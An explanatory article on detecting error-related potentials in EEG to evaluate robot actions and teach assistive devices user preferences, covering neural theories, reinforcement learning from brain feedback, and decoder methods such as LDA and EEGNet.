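# Using EEG to judge whether a robot acts as its user wants, and to teach assistive devices the user's preferences

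## What does it mean to read a person's judgement of a robot from EEG?

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When a person perceives an action as wrong, whether their own or a machine's, the recording briefly changes in a way researchers call an error-related potential (ErrP). Researchers have used this response to teach robots since about 2010. While a person watches the robot, a computer searches their EEG for ErrPs and counts each one against the robot's latest action. Researchers in assistive robotics hope that a robotic arm or powered brace could learn how its user likes things done without the user having to explain.

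A robot arm can carry a cup past a wine glass without hitting it and still pass closer than the person at the table would like. Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021) tested a similar case in *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*. Eight volunteers watched an arm move across a table around a wine glass, and five more had it pick up objects and set them down among obstacles. The volunteers pushed a joystick to start the arm and let go when the path looked wrong. On average, the EEG began to change about a tenth of a second before they let go. Letting go is a movement, and movements also alter the EEG, so the team ran a control experiment in which an operator held the joystick and the participants only watched. The response to bad paths did not differ significantly from the response when participants held the joystick themselves.

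A decoder, a program trained on earlier recordings from the same person, estimates how likely it is that the person perceived an error at a given moment. The recording doesn't show what the error was, such as the arm moving too close to the glass, so the system has to work that out from what the arm was doing at the time.

### The signal and the noise

The EEG signal comes mainly from pyramidal cells, which are large neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. When one of these cells receives input from others, a small voltage builds up along its branches. This voltage is too weak to detect at the scalp, but pyramidal cells lie side by side and point the same way, so their voltages add up when many are active in step. The review *Neural Correlates of Burnout Syndrome Based on Electroencephalography (EEG)* puts the area of cortex needed for a detectable signal at roughly ten square centimetres.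 EEG can follow events within milliseconds, but it locates them poorly because the skull and scalp smear the signal. *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* gives a spatial resolution of 10 to 20 millimetres, and only for activity near the surface.

An event-related potential is the part of the EEG that follows a particular event, such as a tone, a key press or a robot's turn, at a roughly fixed delay. According to the overview *Event-related potential*, waves that peak within about the first 100 milliseconds depend largely on the stimulus's physical properties, while later waves reflect how the person evaluates it. A reaction to a robot's visible action is among the later waves.

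These potentials measure between 1 and 20 microvolts (millionths of a volt) and are mixed with other brain activity and interference from eye movements, muscles and mains electricity. The standard remedy, for which Woodman (2010) cites a paper from 1954, is to repeat the event many times and average the recordings. If every recording consists of the same response *s* plus random noise with standard deviation σ, the average of *N* recordings still contains *s*, but the standard deviation of its noise is only σ/√*N*. A response of 4 microvolts is invisible in a single recording with 20 microvolts of noise, but it stands out in the average of a hundred recordings, where the noise is down to 2 microvolts. In *You Are Wrong!* (Ferrez and Millán, 2005), the averaged curves of the three volunteers fit on an axis from −4 to 4 microvolts, while single recordings from one of them needed an axis from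 −20 to 20.

An experimenter can repeat an event a hundred times, but when a robot brushes against a glass, the decoder has only a single EEG response to classify. This causes much of the difficulty in the field, and it is why results are reported as percentages of responses recognised rather than as certainties.

The error-related potential is an event-related potential that typically consists of a negative swing over the front and middle of the scalp followed by a positive one, though its exact shape and the mental processes it reflects vary with the task. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014), a review of the first decade or so of applications, uses the term for responses to a person's own mistakes, to a machine misreading their command, and to the errors of a machine they are only watching. The response arises without training or effort, which is its main appeal.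 It depends on attention, however, and tends to be smaller when people only monitor a device than when they control it.

### Correct by whose standard?

A robot's action is an error only by some standard, and experiments in this field have used three: a rule set by the experimenter, the user's current goal, and the user's preferences among acceptable actions.

When the experimenter decides what counts as a fault, it can be programmed in advance. *EEG and EMG dataset for the detection of errors* (Kueper, Chari and colleagues, 2024) used a powered elbow support that reversed direction for a quarter of a second in six of every thirty movements. Wearers didn't need an opinion on how the support should behave, because a backward jerk is a fault for everyone. The device's log shows exactly when each reversal happened.

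When the user chooses the goal, their reaction carries information that the robot does not have. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe an experiment in which Iturrate and colleagues asked participants to pick a target for a simulated robot and then watch it move. A step to the left is correct if the chosen target lies to the left and wrong if it lies to the right. However, anyone who learned the target could judge the steps just as well.

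Taste is harder to read, because people can prefer different paths even when they all know the robot's goal. Iwane, Billard and Millán (2023), in *Inferring individual evaluation criteria for reaching trajectories with obstacle avoidance*, analysed how seventeen people judged safe, daring and unsafe paths round a wine glass. The participants agreed in rejecting short paths that came very near the glass and in accepting wide detours, but disagreed about the paths in between. Only responses to these middle paths can reveal taste, since an error response to an imminent collision shows only that the person saw it coming, as anyone would. The EEG reflected some of the differences between people. However, the recordings came from the project of Batzianoulis and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence. A separate group, Kolkhorst, Burgard and Tangermann (2019), in *Learning User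 Preferences for Trajectories from Brain Signals*, also found information about preferences in the EEG of people who watched a robot arm move and then responded to statements about which path was better.

Most studies test only the experimenter's rule or the user's goal. Iwane, Halvagal and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring subjective preferences on robot trajectories using EEG signals*, observed that earlier work had applied the same objective criteria to every participant, and this has not changed much since. Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, found thirteen studies that met their criteria, all done in laboratories. In most, the experimenters had programmed the robot to make mistakes at random on 20 to 35 percent of trials. Their search was narrow, since it left out papers that only build decoders and the thirteen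 do not include the wine-glass experiments, but it gives a fair idea of common practice.

Kueper and colleagues write that EEG can be used to deduce the "subjective correctness" of a robot's behaviour, and credit earlier work by Iturrate and by Kim. An action is subjectively correct if the person using or watching the device judges it to be right, regardless of any outside standard. The term is useful but broad, since a robot heading for the wrong target and a robot passing a glass at an uncomfortable distance are both subjectively incorrect. "Preference" is narrower. It means liking one acceptable way of doing a task more than another. EEG may show that someone noticed an error without revealing anything about their preferences. It may also contain a sign of a preference that is too weak for any device to learn from.

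### Teaching a device by reacting to it

Most attempts to use detected errors to improve a machine's behaviour rely on reinforcement learning, in which the machine learns which actions to take by trying them. After each action it receives a number, the reward. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation, to collect as much reward as possible over time. Normally a programmer has to specify in advance what earns a reward, which is awkward if the right behaviour depends on the user. With ErrPs, the reward comes from the user's reaction instead. Several of the studies reviewed in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022) used only two rewards, −1 if the decoder detected an error response and +1 if it did not.

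Suppose a cursor can step left or right, and a person wants it to go right. The program keeps a score for each move, starting at 0. After trying a move, it shifts that move's score halfway towards the reward.

- The cursor steps left. The decoder detects an error response, the reward is −1, and the score for "left" falls to −0.5.
- The cursor steps right. The decoder detects nothing, the reward is +1, and the score for "right" rises to 0.5. A policy of taking the move with the higher score now sends the cursor right.
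- The cursor steps right again, but this time the decoder raises a false alarm. The score for "right" drops to −0.25, which is still better than −0.5, so the policy does not change.

A second false alarm in a row would lower the score for "right" to −0.625 and send the cursor the wrong way until new error responses corrected the scores. Misreadings therefore slow learning but need not prevent a good result. If the decoder classifies both good and bad steps correctly 80 percent of the time, a step to the right gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average and a step to the left gets −0.6. At 50 percent, both average zero, so the feedback can't be used to learn which direction is better.

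A button could deliver the same +1 and −1 far more reliably. One argument for EEG is convenience. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, point out that giving a robot deliberate feedback all the time is tiring. For someone with a high spinal cord injury or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, other ways of instructing a robot may be physically impossible. Demonstrating a path means moving an arm along it, typing takes hands, and a joystick requires some arm strength. Brain signals can also steer a robot arm directly, but Batzianoulis and colleagues note that this demands continuous concentration and that performance varies with fatigue and workload. They would rather have the arm plan its own way round the obstacle and leave the user to judge whether the path was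 good.

The people with the strongest reason to want such a device have seldom taken part in the experiments. All thirteen volunteers in the main wine-glass experiments were able-bodied. Some encouraging evidence comes from a related study by Spüler and colleagues, reported by Chavarriaga and colleagues, in which six people with motor disabilities, five of them with ALS, used a brain-controlled spelling program. The participants with ALS showed error responses similar to those of healthy users, and using these responses to correct the speller improved its performance.

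### From reaction-time tasks to robot arms

Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues trace the first evidence of an error-processing system in the brain to a 1960s study with implanted electrodes. Holroyd (2004) finds traces of the scalp response in several studies from the 1980s and credits a 1990 paper by Falkenstein and colleagues in Dortmund with starting the surge of research on it. The experiments were choice reaction tasks, in which people press one of two keys as fast as they can and sometimes hit the wrong one. In *Effects of crossmodal divided attention on late ERP components* (1991), the Dortmund group subtracted the average EEG of correct trials from that of incorrect trials and found a large negative wave over the front and middle of the head. Holroyd writes that the early investigators were intrigued because the wave started before the wrong key press. In *A Neural System for Error Detection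 and Compensation* (1993), Gehring and colleagues reported that the response grew when participants tried to be accurate and shrank when they put speed first.

This research moved to machines in 2000, when Schalk and colleagues, in *EEG-based communication*, studied a brain-computer interface, a system that turns brain signals into commands. Theirs moved a cursor to targets on a screen. After wrong selections, they saw a positive potential at the top of the head that peaked at about 180 milliseconds, and they proposed using it to cancel the mistake. Five years later, Ferrez and Millán tested whether an error made purely by the machine would also produce an error response. Three volunteers pressed keys to move a simulated robot left or right, and the researchers made it go the wrong way on a fifth of the steps. The error response appeared, and the decoder recognised about 80 percent of the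 errors and 82 percent of the correct steps from single recordings.

Cancelling a machine's mistake doesn't make the machine less likely to repeat it. Around 2010, Chavarriaga and Millán and, separately, Iturrate and colleagues began to use the user's brain response to change the policy itself. These studies were small. In one, six people watched a cursor, and the learning was computed afterwards from the recordings. In the other, two people watched a simulated robot that learned during the session. Work on personal taste followed from 2019. The tasks have since become more demanding, and *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) uses the response in training a seven-jointed arm to lift and place objects among obstacles. Some of this newer work uses terms from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety*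 (2024) lists training AI on brain data as a possible route to safer systems. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) criticizes earlier systems for reducing the response to a yes or a no, and for often needing a new calibration session for every new user, in which the decoder learns from labelled recordings.

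## What does the error response show, disapproval or surprise?

Penalizing a robot for every detected error response assumes that the response means disapproval, but it might only mean surprise. Most experiments can't distinguish the two because the machine rarely makes errors, so the actions people dislike are also the ones they don't expect. In daily use, people will often feel one without the other. A user may be surprised by a robot's new route round the table but welcome it, or may expect the jerk a powered brace makes every morning and still find it annoying.

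### The parts of the response

When people make a mistake in a reaction-time task, a negative wave over the front and middle of the scalp, called the error-related negativity, peaks about 80 milliseconds after the wrong key press. A positive wave, the error positivity, follows at around 350 milliseconds and is strongest farther back. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, describe muscle recordings that help separate the two waves by detecting when a finger begins the wrong press but stops before the key goes down. The negative wave appears after both these near misses and completed errors, but the positive wave appears only after completed errors. Many researchers therefore connect the positive wave with awareness of the mistake and regard the negative one as more automatic, although Chavarriaga and colleagues cite evidence that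 awareness affects the negative wave too.

Correct key presses also produce a negative wave, at the same place and with the same delay, but smaller. Researchers often overlook it because they subtract the average for correct actions from the average for errors. The size of the wave, rather than its presence, therefore indicates an error.

EEG activity in the theta band, 4 to 8 cycles per second, also rises over the same part of the scalp. Most studies trace the negative wave to the posterior medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and especially to a region there called the anterior cingulate cortex. Source estimates for responses to a machine's errors point to the same region. The review *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* cites a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies that places the anterior cingulate in a network responding to surprise, so the location doesn't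 settle whether the response shows disapproval or surprise.

### How the response varies with the situation

Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues list seven types of error response. The table gives times they report for the four that matter most here, measured from the key press, the feedback or the machine's movement.

| Situation | Example | Waves reported |
|---|---|---|
| The person slips | Pressing the wrong key | Negative at about 80 ms, positive between 200 and 500 ms |
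| The person receives bad feedback | A signal shows that they misjudged a time interval | Negative between 230 and 330 ms |
| A machine disobeys the person | A cursor goes left after a command to go right | Positive at 200 ms, negative at 250 ms, positive at 320 ms, negative at 450 ms |
| A machine errs while the person only watches | A cursor moves away from its target | Positive at 200 ms, negative at 260 ms, positive at 330 ms |

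The main negative wave comes later when the person learns of the error from outside, probably because they must first take in what happened. The timing also varies within a single situation. In an experiment by Iturrate and colleagues that Chavarriaga and colleagues describe, six people watched a cursor, a simulated robot and a real robot. The peaks came at different times in the three tasks, but their size and the overall shape of the response did not differ significantly. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues tried to match the waves to types of error but found no consistent answer.

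The error response to a machine often includes another negative wave between 400 and 550 milliseconds. Somon and colleagues relate it to the N400, which usually follows a word that makes no sense in its sentence. A sequence of movements with an incongruous ending can also evoke an N400. An odd word or gesture isn't necessarily unwelcome, so this part of the response looks more like a reaction to something that doesn't fit than like disapproval.

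### What the theories predict

Holroyd and Coles proposed the most influential theory in 2002. They treat the negative wave as a reward prediction error, the difference between the outcome a person gets and the outcome they expected. Cells that release dopamine become less active when an event is worse than expected, and they proposed that this dip produces the wave in the anterior cingulate. This prediction error is signed, which means it is negative for bad surprises and positive for good ones. *Feedback-Related Negativity and Frontal Midline Theta Reflect Dissociable Processing of Reinforcement* contrasts it with an unsigned prediction error, which grows with the importance of an event whether the event is good or bad. Alexander and Brown based their rival theory on unsigned surprise, proposing that the anterior cingulate predicts the outcomes of actions and responds when a prediction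 is wrong, whether the outcome is better or worse than predicted.

A third explanation, conflict monitoring, is that the wave arises when incompatible responses compete, for example when a finger starts towards the left key although the right one is correct. Somon and colleagues point out that experiments have not found that the wave grows with the amount of conflict. The theory is also hard to apply to someone who is only watching a robot and has no response to prepare.

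A short calculation shows how an experiment could distinguish signed from unsigned prediction errors. Let a good action be worth +1 and a bad one −1, and let *p* be the share of bad actions. A person who has learned this share expects an average value of (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*. The prediction error is then −1 − (1 − 2*p*) = −2(1 − *p*) after a bad action and 1 − (1 − 2*p*) = 2*p* after a good one.

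- With 20 percent errors, a bad action gives −1.6 and a good one +0.4.
- With 50 percent errors, the values are −1 and +1.
- With 70 percent errors, they are −0.6 and +1.4.

If the brain response follows the signed value, good and bad actions stay 2 units apart at every error rate. If it follows only the size of the surprise, errors evoke the larger response when 20 percent of actions are errors, the responses are equal at 50 percent, and good actions evoke the larger response at 70 percent.

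| What the response reflects | Unexpected but welcome action | Expected but unwelcome action |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reward prediction error | No error response, or the opposite change | Weak response |
| Conflict between responses | Strong only if the person was preparing something else | Weak unless the person is preparing to intervene |
| Unsigned surprise | Strong response | Weak response |
| Simple disapproval | No response | Strong response |

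A robot's designer would like to measure simple disapproval, but none of the three theories describes the error response that way. Even the signed prediction error shrinks to zero as a fault becomes completely predictable.

### Experiments with frequent errors

Two early studies raised the error rate to check whether the response occurs only because errors are rare. Ferrez and Millán tested five people with 50 percent errors, and Chavarriaga and Millán tested six with 40 percent. According to Chavarriaga and colleagues, both found responses similar to those at lower error rates, but weaker. At 50 percent, good and bad actions are equally common, so surprise alone can't explain why the responses to them differed, though the groups were very small.

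Pezzetta, Nicolardi and colleagues (2018), in *Error, rather than its probability, elicits specific electrocortical signatures*, made errors more common than correct actions. Twenty-five young adults in a virtual-reality room saw an avatar's arm, positioned as if attached to their own shoulder, reach for a glass and miss on 70 percent of trials. Pezzetta's doctoral thesis, which contains the study, gives the measurements. In the tenth of a second after the movement ended, the EEG over the front and middle of the head averaged 1.8 microvolts for misses and 3.5 for successful grasps, so misses still produced the more negative signal. Theta activity rose about 7 percent after misses and fell about 8 percent after successful grasps. But the later positive wave was almost the same for both, at 5.5 and 5.2 microvolts.

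This is good evidence that the early response does not depend on errors being rare within a session. It doesn't quite exclude surprise, because people have seen hands grasp glasses successfully all their lives, and an hour of misses may not undo that expectation. The thesis suggests that the plan of grasping an object is "deeply encoded in our daily routine", but a user has no comparable history with a new robot arm.

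The later positive wave is more sensitive to how often errors occur. In *Learning From the Slips of Others*, de Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018) analysed data from 19 people who watched computer algorithms indicate which way an arrow pointed. Some algorithms were right 90 percent of the time and others 60 percent. Errors by the more reliable algorithms evoked a late positive wave of 6.3 microvolts, against 3.6 for errors by the less reliable ones. Correct answers evoked 0.2 and 1.2 microvolts. The difference between errors and correct answers fell from 6.1 microvolts to 2.4, about two fifths of its size. In the arithmetic above, pure surprise would cut it to a quarter and a signed prediction error would leave it unchanged, so the late wave seems to reflect mostly surprise, with something else mixed in. The late wave was also larger when participants said they trusted the algorithm more.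 The early negative wave did not change significantly with reliability, but the team warns that it may have been too small for them to detect a change.

The error response is also easier to recognise when errors are rare. In *Assessing the impact of stimulation environment and error probability* (2024), researchers in Milan showed 17 students a video of a car that missed half of its checkpoints, and showed another 17 a version where it missed a fifth. The rarer errors evoked larger peaks. On several measures, including balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of errors and correct actions recognised), a decoder scored above 75 percent for the group that saw fewer errors and below 60 percent for the other. EEG signs of attention in the second before each error were also higher in the group that saw fewer errors, so rarity may have strengthened the response partly by keeping people alert.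 The groups contained different people and each person saw few errors, which weakens the comparison. Still, most robot experiments also keep errors rare, which probably explains some of their decoders' accuracy.

People's behaviour gives separate evidence that errors matter even when they are common. In *Disentangling the impacts of outcome valence and outcome frequency*, participants saw a partner's supposed answers before giving their own. They responded more slowly after seeing an error, whether the partner was wrong half the time or 80 percent of the time.

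### Separating what is good from what is expected

Changing the error rate alters how surprising errors and correct actions are, but it can't make a particular correct action surprising for a reason the viewer understands. Albrecht and Bellebaum (2020), in *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, used a shell game to do this. Thirty-three people watched a player, in fact simulated, follow a ball hidden under one of two moving shells. In half of the trials, the ball switched shells in a way that viewers could see but believed the player could not. Viewers then tended to expect a wrong choice, so a correct one surprised them. The researchers also varied the speed of the shells, since viewers who think the player is guessing should have weaker expectations. The player chose correctly exactly half of the time.

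A negative wave at about 160 milliseconds was larger for choices that viewers had not expected, whether those choices were right or wrong. The effect was small and did not hold in every condition. When the shells moved fast and the ball did not switch, correct choices evoked the larger wave even though viewers mildly expected them. A later negative wave, at about 335 milliseconds, was larger for errors, but only when the shells moved fast. The timing is also inconsistent, because an earlier experiment from the same laboratory had found the effect of expectation in the later wave. *Slip or fallacy?*, a study of pianists from this laboratory, suggests that expectations may completely explain why observed errors and correct actions evoke different responses. The shell-game data don't support that strong a claim. The viewers also had no reason to care whether a stranger found the ball, whereas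 someone whose robot is carrying a full cup has reason to care what it does.

When people receive feedback on their own choices, they have a stake in the outcome, and these experiments mostly find a mixture of disapproval and surprise. In *Emotional State and Feedback-Related Negativity Induced by Positive, Negative, and Combined Reinforcement*, the negative wave was larger after "wrong" than after "correct" and also larger after unexpected than after expected feedback. Being wrong had the stronger effect, with a partial eta squared (a measure of effect size between 0 and 1) of 0.58 against 0.27. *Relative Changes from Prior Reward Contingencies Can Constrain Brain Correlates* reports that wins and losses evoked clearly different responses only when participants expected to do well. That would make sense if badness and surprise both enlarge the wave. A loss is both bad and surprising to someone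 expecting to win, but to someone expecting to lose, the loss is bad and the win is surprising, so the two effects can cancel out. By contrast, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*, used money and painful electric shocks and concluded in favour of unsigned surprise, meaning how unexpected an outcome is, whether good or bad.

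One experiment comes close to the situation of an assistive device. In *Customizing the human-avatar mapping based on EEG error related potentials* (Iwane, Porssut and colleagues, 2024), 37 people in virtual reality reached for a moving target while the software pulled their avatar's hand towards it. The pull made the task easier, and earlier work had found that users tolerate and even prefer such help up to a point. It still evoked error responses, and the decoder's estimate that something was wrong rose with the strength of the pull. After each reach, participants said whether the virtual body had moved exactly as they did and whether it had felt like their own. They tended to notice the pull at a lower strength than the one at which they stopped accepting the body as theirs, although the differences between the thresholds were not statistically significant. The team interprets the error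 response as rejection of the distortion, but it could equally come from noticing the distortion.

### What this means for teaching a device

*The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error* describes a "reverse inference" in studies of social decisions, where researchers see a more negative wave and conclude that the brain registered something worse. A robot that learns from ErrPs relies on the same inference. If the response is partly surprise, some of the robot's rewards will be systematically wrong.

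Suppose a feeding arm always stops a little too far from its user's mouth. The user is used to this, so the decoder detects no error response and the arm receives a reward of +1. One day the arm stops closer, which the user would prefer, but the unexpected movement triggers a response and the arm receives −1. It goes back to stopping too far away and rarely tries the better position again, so the user never gets used to it. Random misreadings average out over many trials, but this error does not, because it consistently favors the stop the user expects over the one the user would prefer.

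The error rate also changes while a device learns. An untrained robot may be wrong most of the time. If the response showed only surprise, the robot's occasional good actions would then evoke the stronger response, and the rewards would favour the wrong actions. Pezzetta and colleagues' results suggest that the early wave and the theta rhythm don't reverse in this way, at least for a fault as obvious as missing a glass. A decoder that relied on the late positive wave would have had almost no signal to use in their experiment. Later in training, surprise helps because the remaining errors are rare and so evoke a stronger response.

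Inattention causes a different problem, because many systems count the absence of a detected response as approval and so treat a user who looks away as approving of everything. Somon and colleagues cite a time-estimation experiment by Kam and colleagues in which the response to feedback shrank when participants' minds wandered. People who supervise dependable machines are especially prone to inattention. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* describes how operators of highly automated systems become less attentive and worse at detecting the system's errors. A sense of control may help. In Pezzetta's data, participants who felt more in control of the avatar's arm had a larger negative wave after its misses (a correlation of −0.50, since a larger wave has a more negative amplitude).

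It is less clear whether the response fades as people get used to a particular fault. De Visser and colleagues' participants watched each algorithm three times, and the late positive wave did not decline steadily. It averaged 5.6 microvolts in the first round, 4.4 in the second and 4.9 in the third. Chavarriaga and Millán found stable responses in recordings made more than 600 days apart. The response therefore survives a long gap between sessions, but this doesn't show whether it would last in someone who wears a faulty brace every day.

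Experimenters could reduce the confusion by including rare but welcome actions and frequent but unwelcome ones in the session that trains the decoder, so that rarity alone no longer predicts the label. In the analysis, they could also estimate how surprising each action was and separate the effect of surprise from that of approval. *Altered Reward Processing in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder* does this for feedback in a learning task, using the size of the surprise and whether the outcome was good or bad as separate predictors of the response on each trial.

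## How does a computer recognise the response to a single action?

To classify a single noisy recording, a decoder compares it with labelled examples of responses to errors and to correct actions.

*Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz, 2019) describes a complete system of this kind, built at Graz University of Technology. Fifteen volunteers steered a robot arm towards one of two targets by sliding a hand across a table. On 30 percent of the trials, the arm stopped responding to the volunteer's hand partway through the movement and rose by 5 centimetres. If the decoder then detected an error response, the arm came back down and the volunteer could finish the movement.

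### From electrodes to a list of numbers

The Graz team placed 61 electrodes on the scalp and three around the eyes, and took 500 readings a second from each. Many decoders use far fewer electrodes. According to Chavarriaga and colleagues, most early studies relied on a few over the front and middle of the head.

Eye movements interfere with EEG because the front of the eyeball is electrically positive relative to the back, so every glance shifts the voltage at the scalp. People follow a moving robot with their eyes. If its wrong moves mostly go left and its correct ones mostly go right, a decoder can score well by detecting where the person is looking. Researchers guard against this by balancing the directions of wrong and correct moves, and Chavarriaga and colleagues report that eye movements have had little influence on the signals the decoders use. In Graz, the volunteers first moved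 their eyes on purpose, which gave the software a pattern to subtract, and then kept their gaze on the target during each trial.

A band-pass filter then keeps only the part of the signal between about 1 and 10 cycles per second, which removes slow drift, mains interference and much of the muscle activity. A live system needs a causal filter, which uses only past readings and delays parts of the signal. In the Graz recordings, this delay made a negative wave that normally comes before the main positive peak appear after it. A filter that also uses later readings avoids this distortion, but Wyman and Hirshfield (2026) point out in *ERP-XTTN* that no live system can reproduce accuracy figures obtained that way.

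Next, the software cuts out a window of the recording. The Graz team used 300 to 750 milliseconds after the arm began to rise. Correct trials contained no such event, so the team cut the window from a point one second after the start. With 61 electrodes and 225 readings from each, a window contains 13,725 numbers, far too many to learn from in a few hundred trials. Principal component analysis, a method that finds the combinations of numbers that vary most, reduced them to about 140 features while keeping 99 percent of the variation.

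### Linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), one of the most common classifiers in this field, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It assumes that error windows and correct windows each scatter around their own average in a bell-shaped cloud, and that the two clouds have the same shape. Let μ₁ be the average error window and μ₀ the average correct window. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. The weights are

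*w* = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

and the score of a new window *x* is

*w*ᵀ*x* − ½*w*ᵀ(μ₁ + μ₀) + ln(π₁/π₀),

where π₁ and π₀ are the expected shares of errors and correct actions. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, as *Geometry-Aware Deep Congruence Networks for Manifold Learning in Cross-Subject Motor Imagery* (2025) sets out. A score above zero means that an error is the more likely explanation, and 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into a probability.

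Suppose that errors evoke 8 microvolts on average at one electrode and correct actions evoke 0, that the noise has a standard deviation of 10 microvolts, and that errors and correct actions are equally common. The weight is 8/100 = 0.08 and the score is 0.08(*x* − 4), so the decoder treats anything above 4 microvolts as an error. It is right about 66 percent of the time. A second electrode that picks up none of the response can still help if its noise is correlated with the first electrode's. If the noise is equally strong at both and the correlation is 0.8, LDA gives the electrodes weights of 0.22 and −0.18. This subtracts much of the shared noise and raises accuracy to about 75 percent.

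Σ is hard to estimate from a short session. For 140 features it has 9,870 separate entries, but the Graz team had 240 calibration trials per person. With fewer trials than features, the estimate can't be inverted. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which *Detecting single-trial EEG evoked potential using a wavelet domain linear mixed model* (2015) describes for error responses. Shrinkage replaces Σ with (1 − γ)Σ + γ*vI*, where *v* is the average variance of the features, *I* is the identity matrix and γ is a number between 0 and 1. This pulls the estimated correlations towards zero, so the decoder relies less on patterns that arose by chance in the calibration data.

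### EEGNet

With LDA, the researcher has to choose the filter and the window in advance. *EEGNet* (2016) introduced a small neural network that learns its own filters. It is a convolutional network, meaning it slides short sets of weights along the recording and computes a weighted sum at each position. The first layer does this along the time axis and works much like a band-pass filter, as *Compact Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Asynchronous Steady-state Visual Evoked Potentials* (2018) explains. The second layer learns how to combine the electrodes, separately for each filter. A third stage summarises each resulting signal over time and mixes the summaries.

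Between these stages, the network averages neighbouring time points, so small shifts in the timing of a response should affect it less than they affect LDA, in which each weight applies to one exact moment. The network is also small enough to train on limited data. The three-electrode version that Wyman and Hirshfield tested has 2,017 adjustable weights.

They compared EEGNet with other methods on people whose recordings were not used in training. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a decoder gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct action. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For people's own errors in a reaction-time task, EEGNet reached 0.87 and a classical method based on covariance patterns reached 0.79. For responses to a machine's errors, EEGNet scored 0.86 and the classical method 0.84 on one dataset, and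 both scored 0.79 on another. EEGNet's advantage is therefore small in the case that matters for robots. Scores varied much more between people, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, than between methods. Chavarriaga and colleagues had similarly concluded that older classifiers all seemed to perform about equally well.

### When the moment of the error is unknown

The computer can easily select the right window of EEG if it knows when the person could have noticed an error. When a cursor moves one step at a time, each jump is such a moment. Most studies classify the EEG at known moments, which is called time-locked decoding. The decoder in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, for example, receives a window that starts when the participant sees the outcome of the robot's action. This method slows the machine down, because it has to pause after each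 action while the response develops. Chavarriaga and colleagues write that experiments typically leave two seconds or more between actions.

A smoothly moving arm has no such moment. If it drifts towards a glass, one person may object as soon as it turns and another only when it gets close. Even a visible event can be a poor guide to when the response starts. Poole and Lee (2023), in *Error-related Potential Variability*, had people steer a ball past obstacles in a game. They marked each collision as the error, but players often saw the collision coming, so the response could begin before the mark. Continuous decoding does not need a known moment, because it slides a window along the EEG and classifies it repeatedly. Spüler and Niethammer (2015), in *Error-related potentials during continuous feedback*, investigated this kind of detection in ten people playing a video game. According to the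 project overview *Feel Your Reach*, the Graz group began with a cursor that volunteers steered by joystick, and analysed the recordings afterwards.

Continuous decoding creates many more opportunities for false alarms. The Graz decoder classified a new window every 18 milliseconds, or more than 100 times in a two-second trial. If each window had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, 63 percent of correct trials would contain at least one. Overlapping windows are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the risk still grows with the number of windows. The team therefore counted a detection only if two consecutive windows exceeded a threshold, which they set for each person to balance missed errors against false alarms.

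In the live test, the decoder recognised 70 percent of the errors, and 86.8 percent of the correct trials passed without any alarm. The scoring was strict, since a correct trial counted as a failure if an alarm came at any point, and an error trial counted as a failure if an alarm came before the fault. However, the arm ignored false alarms, so the volunteers were never interrupted when nothing was wrong.

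*Continuous ErrP detections during multimodal human-robot interaction* (Kim, Maurus and colleagues, 2022), a study at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), reported a higher figure. Nine people watched a simulated humanoid robot at a workbench on the Moon. The robot said it would select a spanner, a screwdriver or a hammer, moved its arm for about five seconds and then pointed at a tool. In a third of the episodes, it pointed at a different tool from the one it had named. Viewers could guess the target from the arm's direction but could be certain only when the robot pointed, so they probably made up their minds at different times.

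The decoder classified a 0.9-second window every 0.05 seconds. For each person, the team trained it on 378 episodes and tested it on another 54. Balanced accuracy averaged 91 percent and ranged from 80 to 97 percent. The team scored only the windows that ended between three and five seconds after the arm began to move, when its position made the target clear. Alarms outside those two seconds did not count, so the result can't be compared directly with the one from Graz. The individual scores are also rough because each person's test included only 18 wrong episodes. The decoder ran live, but the team did not use its output to correct or teach the robot.

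### How far to trust an alarm

Suppose a decoder recognises 80 percent of errors and 80 percent of correct actions. The table shows what happens in 100 actions as the robot improves. The last column assumes that the robot undoes every action that triggers an alarm, and that undoing a correct action counts as a mistake.

| Wrong actions | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Mistakes after undoing |
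|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 20 |
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 50% | 20 |
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 17% | 20 |

The decoder is the same in every row, but its alarms become less reliable as the device improves, because there are more correct actions to misread and fewer errors to find. Undoing flagged actions leaves 20 mistakes whatever the robot's error rate, which helps a robot that is wrong half the time but makes one that is wrong 5 percent of the time much worse. False alarms do less harm when the robot learns from the alarms instead, because a single one changes the policy only slightly. Error responses also tend to be larger when errors are rare, which may offset part of the loss in reliability.

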